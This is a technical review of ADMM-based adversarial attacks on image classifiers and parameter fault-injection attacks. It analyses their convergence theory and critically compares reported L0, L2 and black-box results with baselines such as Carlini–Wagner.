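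Two small problems from the same paper show how much convergence depends on smoothness. Both require $x$ and $y$ to be equal and lie between −1 and 1. The objectives, $x^2 - y^2$ and $-|x| + |y|$, are zero at every permitted point, so every permitted point is optimal. ADMM solves the first problem in finitely many steps for any $\rho$ above 4, even though the last function, $-y^2$, is not convex. On the second, depending on the starting point, $x$ can jump between $2/\rho$ and $-2/\rho$ forever while $y$ stays at zero. The last function, $|y|$, is convex, but it has a kink at zero, where its slope can take any value from −1 to 1. This lets the unscaled dual variable swing between −1 and 1 while $y$ doesn't move. Raising $\rho$ makes the jumps in $x$ smaller but doesn't stop them.

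The table compares the theorem's conditions with the two kinds of L0 attack.

| Condition | Attack on an image | Attack on parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First function lower semicontinuous | holds | holds |
| Loss has a gradient with a finite L | fails for ReLU networks | fails for ReLU networks |
| ρ large compared with L | no finite L exists | no finite L exists |
| Changes stay bounded | pixel range bounds the model copy | nothing in the objective ensures it |
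| Exact updates, or errors with a finite sum | 1,000 Adam steps per round | one gradient step per round |
| Model copy updated last, just before s | holds | holds |

The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each region where the same units are active and jumps at the borders between regions. The margin loss adds jumps where the strongest rival class changes and where the loss reaches its floor. An attack that seeks the smallest change usually ends on or near the boundary where the loss reaches its floor, so the theorem's main condition fails in the area where the attack is meant to finish.

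The pixel range causes a smaller problem. The image attacks enforce it on the model copy through the tanh substitution, which makes the constraint between the copies non-linear, while the theorem requires a linear one. Imposing the range on the sparse copy instead would keep the constraint linear. The L0 step would still be exact, since it would compare zero with the best permitted non-zero value for each entry. The theorem also requires either an objective that grows without limit as the changes grow or some other guarantee that the changes stay bounded. The parameter attack's objective doesn't restrict the changes to a range, and it stays bounded however large they become, because the count can't exceed the number of parameters and the loss is zero once every label is right.

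Wang and colleagues allow inexact updates if the errors sum to a finite total over infinitely many rounds. A fixed budget of 1,000 Adam steps doesn't guarantee that the error shrinks from one round to the next. The theorem also requires the global minimum of the model copy's problem. With $\rho > L$ that problem is convex and Adam has a good chance of solving it accurately, but for a ReLU network it can have several local minima. The theorem describes the limit over infinitely many rounds, while the image attacks stop the L0 loop after ten.

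Even when every condition holds, the conclusion is fairly weak. The iterates stay bounded, and every limit point is stationary, meaning that it satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. If the functions also have the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, which rules out some kinds of endless drifting, the whole sequence converges to one point. Functions made of finitely many polynomial pieces have this property, including the count of nonzero entries and ReLU networks. "Global" in the title of Wang and colleagues' paper means that the result holds from any starting point, not that ADMM finds the global minimum. They show only that the smallest squared movement in the first $k$ rounds shrinks faster than $1/k$, which is much weaker than a linear rate.

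### The linearised version

The parameter attack replaces the loss with a first-order approximation in each round, so it needs a different theorem. Liu, Shen and Gu (2017) describe their proof in *Linearized ADMM for Non-convex Non-smooth Optimization with Convergence Analysis* as the first convergence proof for linearised ADMM on non-convex problems. Zhao and colleagues cite this paper as a motivation for their linearised step.

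The function on the sparse copy can again be non-convex and non-smooth, and the loss again needs a finite $L$. The proof shows that the changes in both copies and the dual variable between iterations go to zero, and that any limit point satisfies the first-order conditions, but it gives no convergence rate. Liu and colleagues say linearisation addresses two problems with updates that are hard to solve: an approximate solution may make ADMM diverge, and a numerical solver may need a lot of computation.

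Their update of the model copy has the same form as the one in the parameter attack, with $\alpha R$ as the weight that keeps $z$ near its previous value. The theorem requires this weight to be at least $L + L^2 + 3$ and $\rho$ to be at least three times its square. If $L$ is 1, the minimum weight is 5 and the minimum $\rho$ is 75. If $L$ is 10, they are 113 and 38,307. These conditions are sufficient, and the algorithm may well converge with much smaller constants. Zhao and colleagues don't report the $\alpha$ or $\rho$ used in their experiments, so readers can't compare them with the bounds.

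Liu and colleagues also linearise the sparse copy's update, moving the copy only part of the way towards $z - s$, with a weight that must exceed $\rho$ by at least $6L^2 + 1$. The parameter attack instead moves it all the way and thresholds exactly, which corresponds to a weight equal to $\rho$. The attack therefore combines the exact sparse step from Wang and colleagues' algorithm with the linearised model step from Liu and colleagues'. A proof for this combination may not be hard to find, but neither theorem, as stated, covers it, even for a smooth network.

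### The rates claimed in the attack papers

In the universal framework paper, Zhao and colleagues claim that ADMM gives "a faster linear convergence rate" than earlier iterative attacks. In *Reinforced Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao and colleagues make the same comparison for essentially the same algorithm but call the rate "second-order".

Second-order convergence usually means that the error is roughly squared in each round, for example from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0001. No theorem discussed here gives ADMM this rate, even for convex problems. The phrase may refer loosely to the $1/r^2$ rate that Hong and Luo mention for an accelerated version of ADMM. That version also requires convexity, and $1/r^2$ is slower than a linear rate.

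In their paper on the parameter attack, Zhao and colleagues cite Hong and Luo as having proved that ADMM has "at least the linear convergence rate", and add that it converges in a few tens of iterations in practice. Hong and Luo proved this for convex functions, exact updates and a small dual step. The L0 attack on a network has a non-convex penalty, a non-convex loss, a linearised update and the standard dual step. Switching to the L2 norm makes the penalty convex but leaves the other three mismatches.

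The attacks may still converge quickly. ADMM reached its final answer on the two-pixel problem by round 6, although that problem also violates the smoothness condition. But evidence that the attacks converge quickly on networks has to come from experiments, and no theorem supports comparing their convergence rates with those of other attacks.

### A run that never settles

The two-pixel classifier can show how the method fails. The objective is now

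$$\lVert\delta\rVert_0 + 10\max(0,\; 1 - 2z_1 - z_2).$$

Lowering the loss weight from 20 to 10 changes none of the iterates for $\rho = 20$, so that run still settles on $(0.512, 0)$. The run with $\rho = 4$, also starting from zero, is as follows.

| Round | Sparse copy δ | Model copy z | Dual s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.2) | (−0.4, −0.2) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0) | (0.56, −0.12) | (−0.16, −0.08) |
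| 3 | (0.72, 0) | (0.56, −0.08) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.2) | (−0.4, −0.2) |

Round 4 is identical to round 1, so the method repeats these three rounds for ever.

The cause is the threshold $\sqrt{2/\rho}$, which is 0.707 for $\rho = 4$ and 0.316 for $\rho = 20$. The smallest change to the first pixel that succeeds alone is 0.5. In round 3 the model copy already fools the classifier, so the loss has zero gradient and the dual variable returns to zero. The next target for the sparse copy is then $z$, whose larger entry, 0.56, is big enough to succeed but below the threshold of 0.707. The threshold sets both entries to zero, and the run starts again. With $\rho = 20$ the threshold is below 0.5, so it keeps a first-pixel change that is just large enough to succeed.

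A one-pixel change of 0.75 would be a stable answer for $\rho = 4$, because it succeeds as an attack and exceeds the cut-off. The run never reaches such an answer, because the model copy moves only as far as the loss requires.

An attack that reports only its final iterate can discard a good result from an earlier round. In rounds 2 and 3, the sparse copy succeeds with one changed pixel, the fewest possible. If the attack stops after ten rounds, as the image attacks do, it ends on a repeat of round 1, where the sparse copy is zero. The attack then appears to have failed, although it found a one-pixel solution in six of the ten rounds. The final model copy succeeds but changes both pixels. An implementation should therefore test the sparse copy in every round and keep the successful one with the fewest changes. Each test takes one forward pass through the network, which is negligible compared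 with 1,000 steps of Adam.

### Why convergence does not make the count small

If a run converges, the theorems guarantee a stationary point, which for a smooth convex function would be a minimum. When the objective includes the number of changed entries, this guarantee is of little use, because every successful attack is a local minimum, however many entries it changes.

To prove this, take any change $\delta$ whose margin loss is zero, with $\kappa = 0$ so that the loss can't go below zero. Let $m$ be the magnitude of its smallest non-zero entry, and consider any other change $\delta'$ that differs from $\delta$ by less than $m$ in every entry. No non-zero entry of $\delta$ can become zero in $\delta'$, so the count of $\delta'$ is at least as large. Its loss is also at least as large, because the loss of $\delta$ is already the lowest possible. Hence

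$$\lVert\delta'\rVert_0 + g(\delta') \;\ge\; \lVert\delta\rVert_0 + g(\delta),$$

and $\delta$ is a local minimum. If $\delta$ is zero there is nothing to prove, since the objective can't go below zero. The argument uses nothing about the network, and it also works for $\kappa > 0$ when the loss has reached its floor. An attack that alters all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is a local minimum as long as it succeeds.

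Making no change is also a local minimum, even though the attack then fails. This is because any non-zero change raises the count by at least 1, and a small enough change lowers a continuous loss by less than 1. In the two-pixel problem, the objective is 10 with no change, 2 at $(0.4, 0.2)$ and 1 at $(0.5, 0)$, and all three are local minima. Convergence to a stationary point therefore does not guarantee a small count or a successful attack.

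The hard-thresholding step is a little more selective than these first-order conditions. Suppose that the loop has stopped at a point where the loss is smooth, so that $\delta = z$ and $s = \nabla g(z)/\rho$. The threshold returns each changed entry exactly as it was, which is possible only if

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i} = 0 \;\text{ and }\; |\delta_i| \ge \sqrt{2/\rho} \quad\text{for changed entries}, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}\right| \le \sqrt{2\rho} \quad\text{for unchanged ones}.$$

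The second condition rules out small changes, and the third prevents the loop from leaving an entry unchanged when changing it would reduce the loss very steeply. Both weaken as $\rho$ grows, and neither directly limits the number of changed entries. With $\rho = 40$, the starting value for CIFAR-10, a successful attack that changed every entry by 0.3 could satisfy all the conditions.

The convergence theorems therefore require a large $\rho$, while a sparse attack is easier to find with a small one. The simple argument above needs $\rho > 2L$, which means the cut-off must be below $1/\sqrt{L}$. If $L$ is 100, the cut-off must be below 0.1. Raising the loss weight $c$ to make the attack more likely to succeed raises $L$ in proportion, so the cut-off must be lower still.

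We can make the two-pixel problem satisfy the theorem by limiting each pixel's change to between −1 and 1 on the sparse copy and replacing the corner of the loss with a short parabola that begins when the rival's lead falls below 0.1. The gradient then has a finite $L$ of 500, and Wang and colleagues' bound requires $\rho$ to be above 2,002. With $\rho = 2{,}500$ the cut-off is only 0.028, but the first update moves the model copy by just $(0.008, 0.004)$. The target for the next sparse copy is $(0.016, 0.008)$, and both entries are set to zero because they are below the cut-off. One round later the model copy is back at zero and nothing changes after that. The method has converged, as the theorem guarantees, but to a solution that leaves both pixels unchanged.

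This happens because the model copy's first step shrinks in proportion to $1/\rho$, while the threshold shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. At a more moderate $\rho = 100$, the steps are large enough to pass the threshold, but the threshold is too low to remove the unnecessary second pixel. The one-pixel answer appears at $\rho = 20$, far below the values the theorem covers. An attacker therefore has little choice but to try several values of $\rho$ and compare the successful results, as the image attacks do with nine values.

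## Experiments on image inputs

Convergence theory doesn't predict how few pixels an ADMM attack will change, so this has to be measured on trained networks. Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on three networks in the universal framework paper of 2018. They trained one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, each with four convolutional layers (which detect local patterns) and two fully connected layers. The MNIST network classifies 99.5% of test images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network 80%. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used Inception v3, an existing Google network whose five most likely labels include the correct one for 96% of images.

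This set-up comes from Carlini and Wagner, who had copied the two small networks from earlier work on a defence. The CIFAR-10 network was weak even in 2016, when the best networks reached 95% accuracy. It was also badly overfitted, with 98% accuracy on its training images. The results below may not carry over to better networks.

For the L0 experiments, Zhao and colleagues drew 500 test images from MNIST and 500 from CIFAR-10 and targeted all nine wrong labels for each image, giving 4,500 targeted attempts per dataset for each attack. They report the number of changes for the easiest label, a random label (the "average case") and the hardest label.

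### The baseline: freezing pixels one at a time

The baseline was Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which reduces the number of changed pixels indirectly, by shrinking the set of pixels it may change. This set starts as the whole image. In each round, the attack runs an L2 attack on the set using ordinary gradient descent. It then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the pixel's change by the slope of the loss at that pixel. It restores the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and removes it from the set. When too few pixels remain for the L2 attack to succeed, the procedure returns the last image that succeeded, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also describes.

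On the two-pixel classifier from the earlier sections, the first L2 attack finds the change $(0.4, 0.2)$. The rival's lead falls by 2 per unit of change in the first pixel and by 1 per unit in the second, so the pixels contribute 0.8 and 0.2. The attack therefore freezes the second pixel, and the next round finds $(0.5, 0)$. Freezing the first pixel as well would leave nothing to change, so the attack returns $(0.5, 0)$, which is the best possible result. Unlike ADMM's one-pixel answer, it required no tuning of $\rho$.

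When Carlini and Wagner left the slope out of this ranking and froze the pixel with the smallest change, their attack changed 1.5 times as many pixels. They also have to choose the loss weight $c$, which they start at 0.0001 and double until the L2 attack succeeds.

Reducing an MNIST image from 784 free pixels to 16, one at a time, takes 768 rounds. To save time, each round starts from the previous round's solution, which is usually close to the new one. Carlini and Wagner report that the procedure then takes about as long as one ordinary L2 attack on the small images, though it is much slower on ImageNet.

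This method's weakness is that it can't restore a frozen pixel, even one that looked unimportant early on but would be valuable once others are frozen. ADMM can drop a pixel in one round and restore it in the next, which is a plausible reason to expect it to find smaller sets of pixels.

### Counts of changed pixels

Both attacks reached the target label in every attempt. The average numbers of changes were as follows.

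| Dataset and attack | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 8.1 | 17.48 | 31.48 |
| MNIST, ADMM | 8 | 15.71 | 25.87 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 8.6 | 19.6 | 34.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ADMM | 8.25 | 18.8 | 31.2 |

With a random target label, ADMM changes 10% fewer pixels than greedy freezing on MNIST and 4% fewer on CIFAR-10. With the hardest label, it changes 18% and 9% fewer. Perhaps the gap widens because a harder target requires changing more pixels, which gives greedy freezing more chances to discard the wrong one.

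Zhao and colleagues report only averages, with no measure of spread, but the baseline's original results can serve as a rough check. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner reported 16 changes for a random label and 33 for the hardest, close to the rerun. On CIFAR-10 they reported 13 and 24, well below the rerun and also below ADMM. The networks and images differed, so this doesn't prove that the older attack is better. But for a random label on CIFAR-10, the two baseline runs differ by 6.6 changes, about eight times ADMM's advantage of 0.8. The result for the hardest label on MNIST is more convincing, because ADMM's advantage is 5.6 changes and the two baseline runs differ by only 1.5.

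The CIFAR-10 comparison also depends on whether changes are counted by pixel or by element. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and their attack can change either all three colour values of a pixel or none of them. Zhao and colleagues count individual elements of the image. If they did so for both attacks, they put Carlini and Wagner's at a disadvantage, because it doesn't try to limit how many of the three values change in a pixel it is allowed to alter. The problem doesn't arise on MNIST, because its images are greyscale.

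There is no L0 result for ADMM on ImageNet, so its counts of changed pixels come only from images at most 32 pixels wide. Carlini and Wagner had reported an ImageNet result for their own L0 attack, which changed an average of 410 of the 89,401 pixels to reach a random label and 5,200 to reach the least likely one. Papers on later attacks report better results than ADMM's.

### L2 results, and what the averages leave out

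For the L2 experiments, Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 images with nine labels each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 images with nine random labels each for ImageNet. The table gives the average length of the change.

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner, random label | ADMM, random label | Carlini–Wagner, hardest label | ADMM, hardest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.002 | 1.873 | 2.598 | 2.445 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.347 | 0.337 | 0.481 | 0.476 |
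| ImageNet | 0.681 | 0.568 | 0.866 | 0.701 |

Zhao and colleagues claim a 100% success rate in their abstract, but for the hardest labels on ImageNet their attack's success rate is 97%, compared with 100% for the baseline. In *ADMM attack*, a conference paper on the same kind of framework, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2019) claim only a "high" success rate.

The failures matter because the averages include only successful attempts. An attack that fails on the hardest images can look better than one that succeeds on them with large changes. The effect is probably too small to explain the gap here. For ADMM's average to rise from 0.701 to the baseline's 0.866, the 3% of attempts that failed would have needed changes averaging about 6.2, roughly nine times the average of the rest. The improvement on ImageNet therefore seems real, at least for this network and these 100 images.

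The smaller improvements are less certain. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) has nine authors, including all four from the universal framework paper. They reran the same baseline on MNIST and measured 1.9 for a random label and 2.45 for the hardest label, which nearly erases ADMM's lead.

Zhao and colleagues claim to beat Carlini and Wagner's attacks in every category, but in the L-infinity experiments they compare ADMM only with two simpler gradient methods. Carlini and Wagner had already reported that, for a random target label on MNIST, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.16, compared with 0.178 for ADMM.

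### The cost of one attempt

The L0 attack, like the L2 attack, takes 90,000 gradient steps per attempt (nine search steps × ten rounds × 1,000 Adam steps). The L2 attack runs ADMM once and tries nine values of $c$ in every round, whereas the L0 attack runs ADMM nine times, each with a different value of $\rho$, and keeps the best result. The 4,500 attempts on one dataset therefore take 405 million gradient steps. Zhao and colleagues do not report running times.

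They also don't say how many iterations they allowed the baseline. Xu and colleagues gave the Carlini–Wagner attack nine search steps of up to 1,000 iterations each, or at most 9,000 in all. The two papers report identical baseline results for CIFAR-10, which suggests that they used the same settings. If so, ADMM was allowed ten times as many iterations as the baseline.

Extra gradient steps might account for some of ADMM's lead. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam comes within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 steps for 92% of attacks, and they ran 10,000 steps when they compared loss functions. ADMM's L2 advantage for random and hardest labels on the two small datasets is between 1% and 6%, about as much as extra steps might gain. Showing that the splitting itself helps would require giving both attacks the same number of gradient steps.

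### A penalty on regions instead of pixels

An attack that changes twenty scattered pixels and one that changes a single patch of twenty pixels have the same L0 count. Xu and colleagues wanted to favour the patch, partly because a compact change is easier to interpret. Their attack, StrAttack, divides the image into regions $G_1, G_2, \dots$ and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; g(\delta) + \gamma\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \tau\sum_i \lVert\delta_{G_i}\rVert_2,$$

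with limits on each pixel's value and on how much it may change. The regions are 2 by 2 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 13 by 13 for ImageNet.

The last term, the group lasso, adds up the Euclidean lengths of the changes in all the regions, so it grows with the size of the changes as well as the number of regions changed. It is a convex substitute for counting changed regions, just as L1 is for counting changed values, and both still tend to produce exact zeros.

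Two copies are no longer enough, because the objective has several awkward parts. StrAttack uses four: the model copy $z$, a copy for the squared length, a copy $y$ for the regions and a copy for the pixel limits. Every copy except $z$ has its own dual variable and must agree with $z$. Given $z$, the other three don't interact, so the algorithm can update them in parallel, each with an exact formula. The squared-length copy shrinks by a constant factor, and the pixel-limit copy moves any value outside its range to the nearest permitted one. The region copy follows

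$$y_{G} = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\tau}{\rho\lVert a_{G}\rVert_2}\Big)\,a_{G},$$

where $a$ is again the model copy minus the scaled dual variable. This is the update for the unsquared L2 norm, applied to one region at a time. On the whole image that update couldn't produce a sparse change, but here it can erase one region and keep the next. Suppose $\tau/\rho$ is 0.3. Four changes of 0.1 have length 0.2, so they all become zero. The changes $(0.3, 0.4, 0, 0)$ have length 0.5 and shrink to $(0.12, 0.16, 0, 0)$.

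ADMM didn't need the substitute. With a penalty of $\tau$ for each changed region, regardless of the size of the change, the exact update would leave $a_G$ unchanged if $\lVert a_G\rVert_2^2$ exceeds $2\tau/\rho$ and set it to zero otherwise. This is hard thresholding applied to regions, and it takes just as little computation.

Xu and colleagues update the model copy with the same kind of linearised step as in the parameter attack, except that $z$ is pulled towards three other copies instead of one. The regions may also overlap, but each region then needs its own copy of the whole change, which takes far more memory.

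After the run, they set the smallest 3% of the non-zero changes to zero and optimised the rest again without the region penalty. This refinement worked for 73% of the results.

StrAttack reached the target label in every reported case and changed far fewer values than Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. The averages for a random label are:

| Dataset | Values changed, Carlini–Wagner L2 | Values changed, StrAttack | L2 length, Carlini–Wagner L2 | L2 length, StrAttack |
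|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 493.4 | 119.4 | 1.9 | 2.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,956 | 487 | 0.347 | 0.353 |
| ImageNet | 263,140 | 52,328 | 0.679 | 1.06 |

The comparison favors StrAttack, because the objective of an L2 attack does not encourage sparsity. ADMM's L0 attack changed about 16 values on MNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10, while StrAttack changed roughly 8 and 26 times as many, respectively. StrAttack is better understood as a compromise that leaves most of the image unchanged without making very large changes to the rest. On CIFAR-10, its largest change to any value averages only 0.05.

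Deleting the small changes from an L2 attack doesn't achieve the same result. When Xu and colleagues cut the number of changes in the L2 attack to match StrAttack's, only 6.7% of the images still fooled the network.

A class activation map marks the parts of an image that most support a given label. In 500 ImageNet examples, the ratio of the length of the change inside the marked parts to its total length averaged 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for the L2 attack. Both attacks therefore concentrate on the features the network relies on, but StrAttack does so more.

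### Tests against defences

The first defence in these papers is defensive distillation. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a constant $T$ before the softmax, then trains a second network of the same shape on the first one's probabilities. The defender then uses the second network without the division, so its logits are about $T$ times larger than usual. With $T = 100$, the softmax outputs are so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients round to zero in standard floating-point arithmetic, and attacks that rely on those gradients stall.

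The margin loss avoids the problem because it uses the logits directly. Carlini and Wagner had already used it to break the defence in 2016. Distillation raised their average L0 count for a random label only from 16 to 19 on MNIST and from 13 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues report 100% success for all four ADMM attacks at every value of $T$ they tried. This result tests the loss they borrowed and provides little evidence about ADMM.

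A 100% success rate isn't surprising for an attack that may change the image without limit, since it could replace the image with a picture of the target class. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much more the attack has to change an image to fool the distilled networks, which would be more informative than the success rate.

They also retrained the MNIST network on 9,000 stored adversarial images with the correct labels. The ADMM L2 attack still always succeeded, but it needed larger changes. Retraining on ADMM images gave somewhat better protection than retraining on Carlini–Wagner images. Xu and colleagues ran the same kind of test with StrAttack and saw almost no such difference. The average length of the change for a random label rose from 2.16 to 2.58 after retraining on Carlini–Wagner images, and to 2.61 after retraining on StrAttack images. Neither paper reports how retraining affects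 the number of changed pixels.

Retraining on stored adversarial images is a weak defence because those images exploit weaknesses of the old network, and the attacker can compute new images for the retrained one. Min-max adversarial training is more demanding because the defender attacks the current network at each training step and trains it on the resulting images. This minimises the loss under the strongest attack the defender can find.

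Only Xu and colleagues tested a network trained this way, on MNIST. They limited the change to each pixel and counted any wrong label as a success. StrAttack succeeded on 1% of images with a limit of 0.1, 2% with 0.2, 10% with 0.3 and 99% with 0.4. Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack, which is dense, did about equally well, with 10% at 0.3 and 96% at 0.4. The defence therefore held against both attacks up to a limit of 0.3. StrAttack changed fewer pixels, an average of 279 compared with 723.

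This experiment doesn't test robustness to an L0 attack, which can change a pixel by any amount, even from black to white. A network trained to resist small changes across the whole image could still be vulnerable to large changes in a few pixels, but none of these papers includes a test of the ADMM L0 attack on a min-max trained network.

### Attacks without gradients

All the attacks so far need the network's gradients. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who can only submit images and see the outputs. ADMM suits this setting because only the model copy's update involves the network. The sparse copy's update has a different formula for each norm, but neither it nor the dual variable's update uses the network.

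If the attacker sees the probabilities, even the margin loss survives. The difference between the logarithms of two softmax probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so a loss on log-probabilities gives the same margin. What's missing is its gradient, which ZO-ADMM ("zeroth-order" ADMM) estimates from the loss at random nearby points:

$$\hat\nabla g(z) = \frac{d}{\nu Q}\sum_{j=1}^{Q}\big[g(z + \nu u_j) - g(z)\big]\,u_j.$$

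Each $u_j$ is a random direction of length 1, $\nu$ is the distance moved, and $d$ is the number of input values. If the loss rises in some direction, the estimate shifts toward it. The factor $d$ corrects for the fact that a random direction captures, on average, only $1/d$ of the gradient. With $Q = 20$ directions, one estimate takes 21 queries.

ZO-ADMM uses this estimate in the linearised step, so each round needs only one estimate. Running a thousand Adam steps per round, as the white-box attack does, would take 21,000 queries per round.

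BO-ADMM uses Bayesian optimisation instead. It fits a statistical model to the losses seen so far. The model predicts the loss of any untried change and how uncertain that prediction is, and BO-ADMM next queries the change with the largest expected improvement. The table compares both methods with ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time.

| Dataset and attack | Success rate | Queries to first success |
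|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ZOO | 98.8% | 12,161 |
| MNIST, ZO-ADMM | 98.3% | 494 |
| MNIST, BO-ADMM | 87% | 52 |
| CIFAR-10, ZOO | 97.6% | 9,982 |
| CIFAR-10, ZO-ADMM | 98.7% | 421 |
| CIFAR-10, BO-ADMM | 84.1% | 46 |
| ImageNet, ZOO | 78% | 2.11 million |
| ImageNet, ZO-ADMM | 97% | 16,058 |

ZOO is a weak baseline because estimating one coordinate at a time takes many queries. On ImageNet, a newer query-limited attack succeeded 98% of the time with 34,128 queries, about twice as many as ZO-ADMM needed. An appendix table lists counts ten times higher for both attacks, without explanation, but the ratio is about the same.

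The query counts also stop at the first success, when the change to the image may still be large. ZO-ADMM then makes further queries to shrink the change. Its final L2 length on MNIST averages 1.975, about the same as the 1.962 that Zhao and colleagues measured for the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. Because BO-ADMM makes few queries, its changes remain much larger, at 7.7 on MNIST and about thirteen times the length of ZO-ADMM's on CIFAR-10. Starting with BO-ADMM and finishing with ZO-ADMM reached ZO-ADMM's usual length in 380 queries on MNIST and 320 on CIFAR-10.

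An attacker who sees only the label has a harder task, because the loss takes two values and is flat almost everywhere. Zhao and colleagues average the loss over ten slightly perturbed copies of the image, which gives a rough slope near the decision boundary. They also start from an image that already has the target label and reduce its distance from the original. This version needed 7,603 queries on MNIST and 6,213 on CIFAR-10 to reach their reported L2 lengths, compared with 25,328 and 16,720 for an earlier label-only attack. The targeted attack on ImageNet took about 1.5 million queries.

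Nearly all these experiments minimise the L2 norm. The one L0 result is for MNIST, where ZO-ADMM had access to the model's output probabilities, always succeeded and changed 18.5 pixels on average. The white-box attack changed 15.71, though on different images, which would mean that an attack without gradients has to change only about three more pixels. Zhao and colleagues give no query count for this experiment, and the L2 length they list for it, 9.72, is impossible. If no pixel changes by more than 1 and 18.5 pixels change on average, the average length can be at most 4.3. The number would make sense as a squared length, so the problem may be an error in the table rather than in the attack.

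## Experiments on model parameters

*Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017) proposed the first attacks that make a network misclassify chosen images by changing its parameters. The two attacks are heuristics that do not use ADMM, and later papers use them as baselines.

The single bias attack changes only one parameter, a bias. The last layer of a classifier computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant, the bias. If the target class's logit is 3 below the highest on some image, raising its bias by slightly more than 3 makes the network choose that class. But the target's logit rises by the same amount on every other image, so the network also changes its label for some of them. Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) note in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* that the attack can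 also use the bias of a hidden unit, but only in networks with ReLU units and only with a severe change to the bias.

The gradient descent attack spreads the change over many weights to do less damage elsewhere. It uses the gradient to find which weights most affect the probability of the target label. It then compresses the result by setting the smallest change to zero, checking that the attack still works, and repeating. This is much like the greedy freezing in Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack on images. Dumont and colleagues put the number of altered parameters on the order of a thousand, although this number depends strongly on the layer.

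### The fault sneaking attack

Zhao and colleagues replaced these heuristics with a single objective, which adds one weighted margin loss per image to the size of the change:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D(\delta) + \sum_{i=1}^{R} c_i \max\Big(\max_{j\neq y_i} Z(\theta+\delta, x_i)_j - Z(\theta+\delta, x_i)_{y_i},\; 0\Big),$$

where $y_i$ is the chosen wrong label for the first $S$ images and the correct label for the rest, and $D$ is either the L0 norm or the unsquared L2 norm. All $R$ losses depend on the same parameters, so a step that corrects one label can break another.

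The number of images also explains why the attack uses a linearised step. With $R = 1{,}000$, running 1,000 Adam steps, as the image attacks do, would require a million forward and backward passes per round. The linearised step needs one gradient per image, or 1,000 passes per round.

The experiments used two networks with the same design, one for MNIST with 99.5% test accuracy and one for CIFAR-10 with 79.5%. Each network has convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers with 205,000, 40,200 and 2,010 parameters. The last layer maps 200 inputs to 10 classes, so it has 2,000 weights and 10 biases.

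### Which parameters to change

Zhao and colleagues first ran the L0 attack on each fully connected layer of the MNIST network separately, with no images to preserve ($R = S$).

| Layer | Parameters | Changed for 1 image | Changed for 4 images | Changed for 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 205,000 | 14,016 (7%) | 40,649 (20%) | 120,597 (59%) |
| Second | 40,200 | 5,390 (13%) | 14,086 (35%) | 34,069 (85%) |
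| Last | 2,010 | 222 (11%) | 682 (34%) | 1,755 (87%) |

Attacking the last layer requires changing by far the fewest parameters, which they attribute to that layer's more direct influence on the output. All their later experiments therefore change only the last layer. However, the attack on the first layer changes the smallest share of its layer's parameters.

None of these counts is close to the minimum. An attack on one image with nothing to preserve can succeed by raising only the target's bias, so the minimum in the last layer is one parameter. In the same paper, an attack restricted to biases succeeded by changing two. Those two biases were also available to the attack that changed 222 parameters, but ADMM did not find the smaller solution. ADMM can stop at a larger solution because every successful change is a local minimum of an objective that counts changed parameters.

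The 222 changed parameters may be all those that had a non-zero gradient. In the last layer, the gradient of the margin loss involves only the target class and its strongest rival. For each of these two classes, it is non-zero for the bias and for the weights on whichever of the 200 inputs are non-zero for that image. If 110 inputs were non-zero, that would give $2 \times 110 + 2 = 222$ parameters. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't list the changed parameters, but if it is right, hard thresholding removed nothing.

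Changing only biases always succeeded with two images, where the attack changed four biases, but its success rate was 0% with four or eight images. Changing only weights succeeded every time, but required 715 changes for four images and 1,644 for eight.

A bias shifts a logit equally on every image, which makes some combinations of labels impossible. To turn a 3 into an 8 and an 8 into a 3, for example, the attacker would have to both raise and lower the bias of class 8 relative to that of class 3. More generally, two images can receive different labels $t_1$ and $t_2$ only if, before the attack, the logit of $t_1$ minus the logit of $t_2$ is larger on the first image than on the second. Four images with four different targets have to meet six such conditions. The 0% must mean that an attempt counts as a failure unless every image receives its target label, since a large enough bias can always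 change at least one image to its target.

Zhao and colleagues take this to demonstrate the limits of the single bias attack. The criticism is fair when attacking several images with different targets. However, the single bias attack is optimal under the L0 norm when attacking only one image, if the effect on other images does not matter.

### Sparse only by comparison

Preserving more images makes the changes much less sparse. The next table compares the two penalties on the last layer of the MNIST network.

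| Labels to change (S), images in all (R) | Parameters changed, L0 attack | Parameters changed, L2 attack | L2 norm, L0 attack | L2 norm, L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10 | 1,026 | 1,431 | 863 | 393 |
| 5, 10 | 1,208 | 1,432 | 804 | 344 |
| 5, 20 | 1,606 | 1,964 | 498 | 226 |

Each version of the attack does better on the measure it minimises. When the attack must change the label of one image and keep those of nine others, the L0 version modifies 28% fewer parameters than the L2 version, but the L2 norm of its change is 2.2 times as large. The L0 version still modifies 1,026 of the layer's 2,010 parameters, about half.

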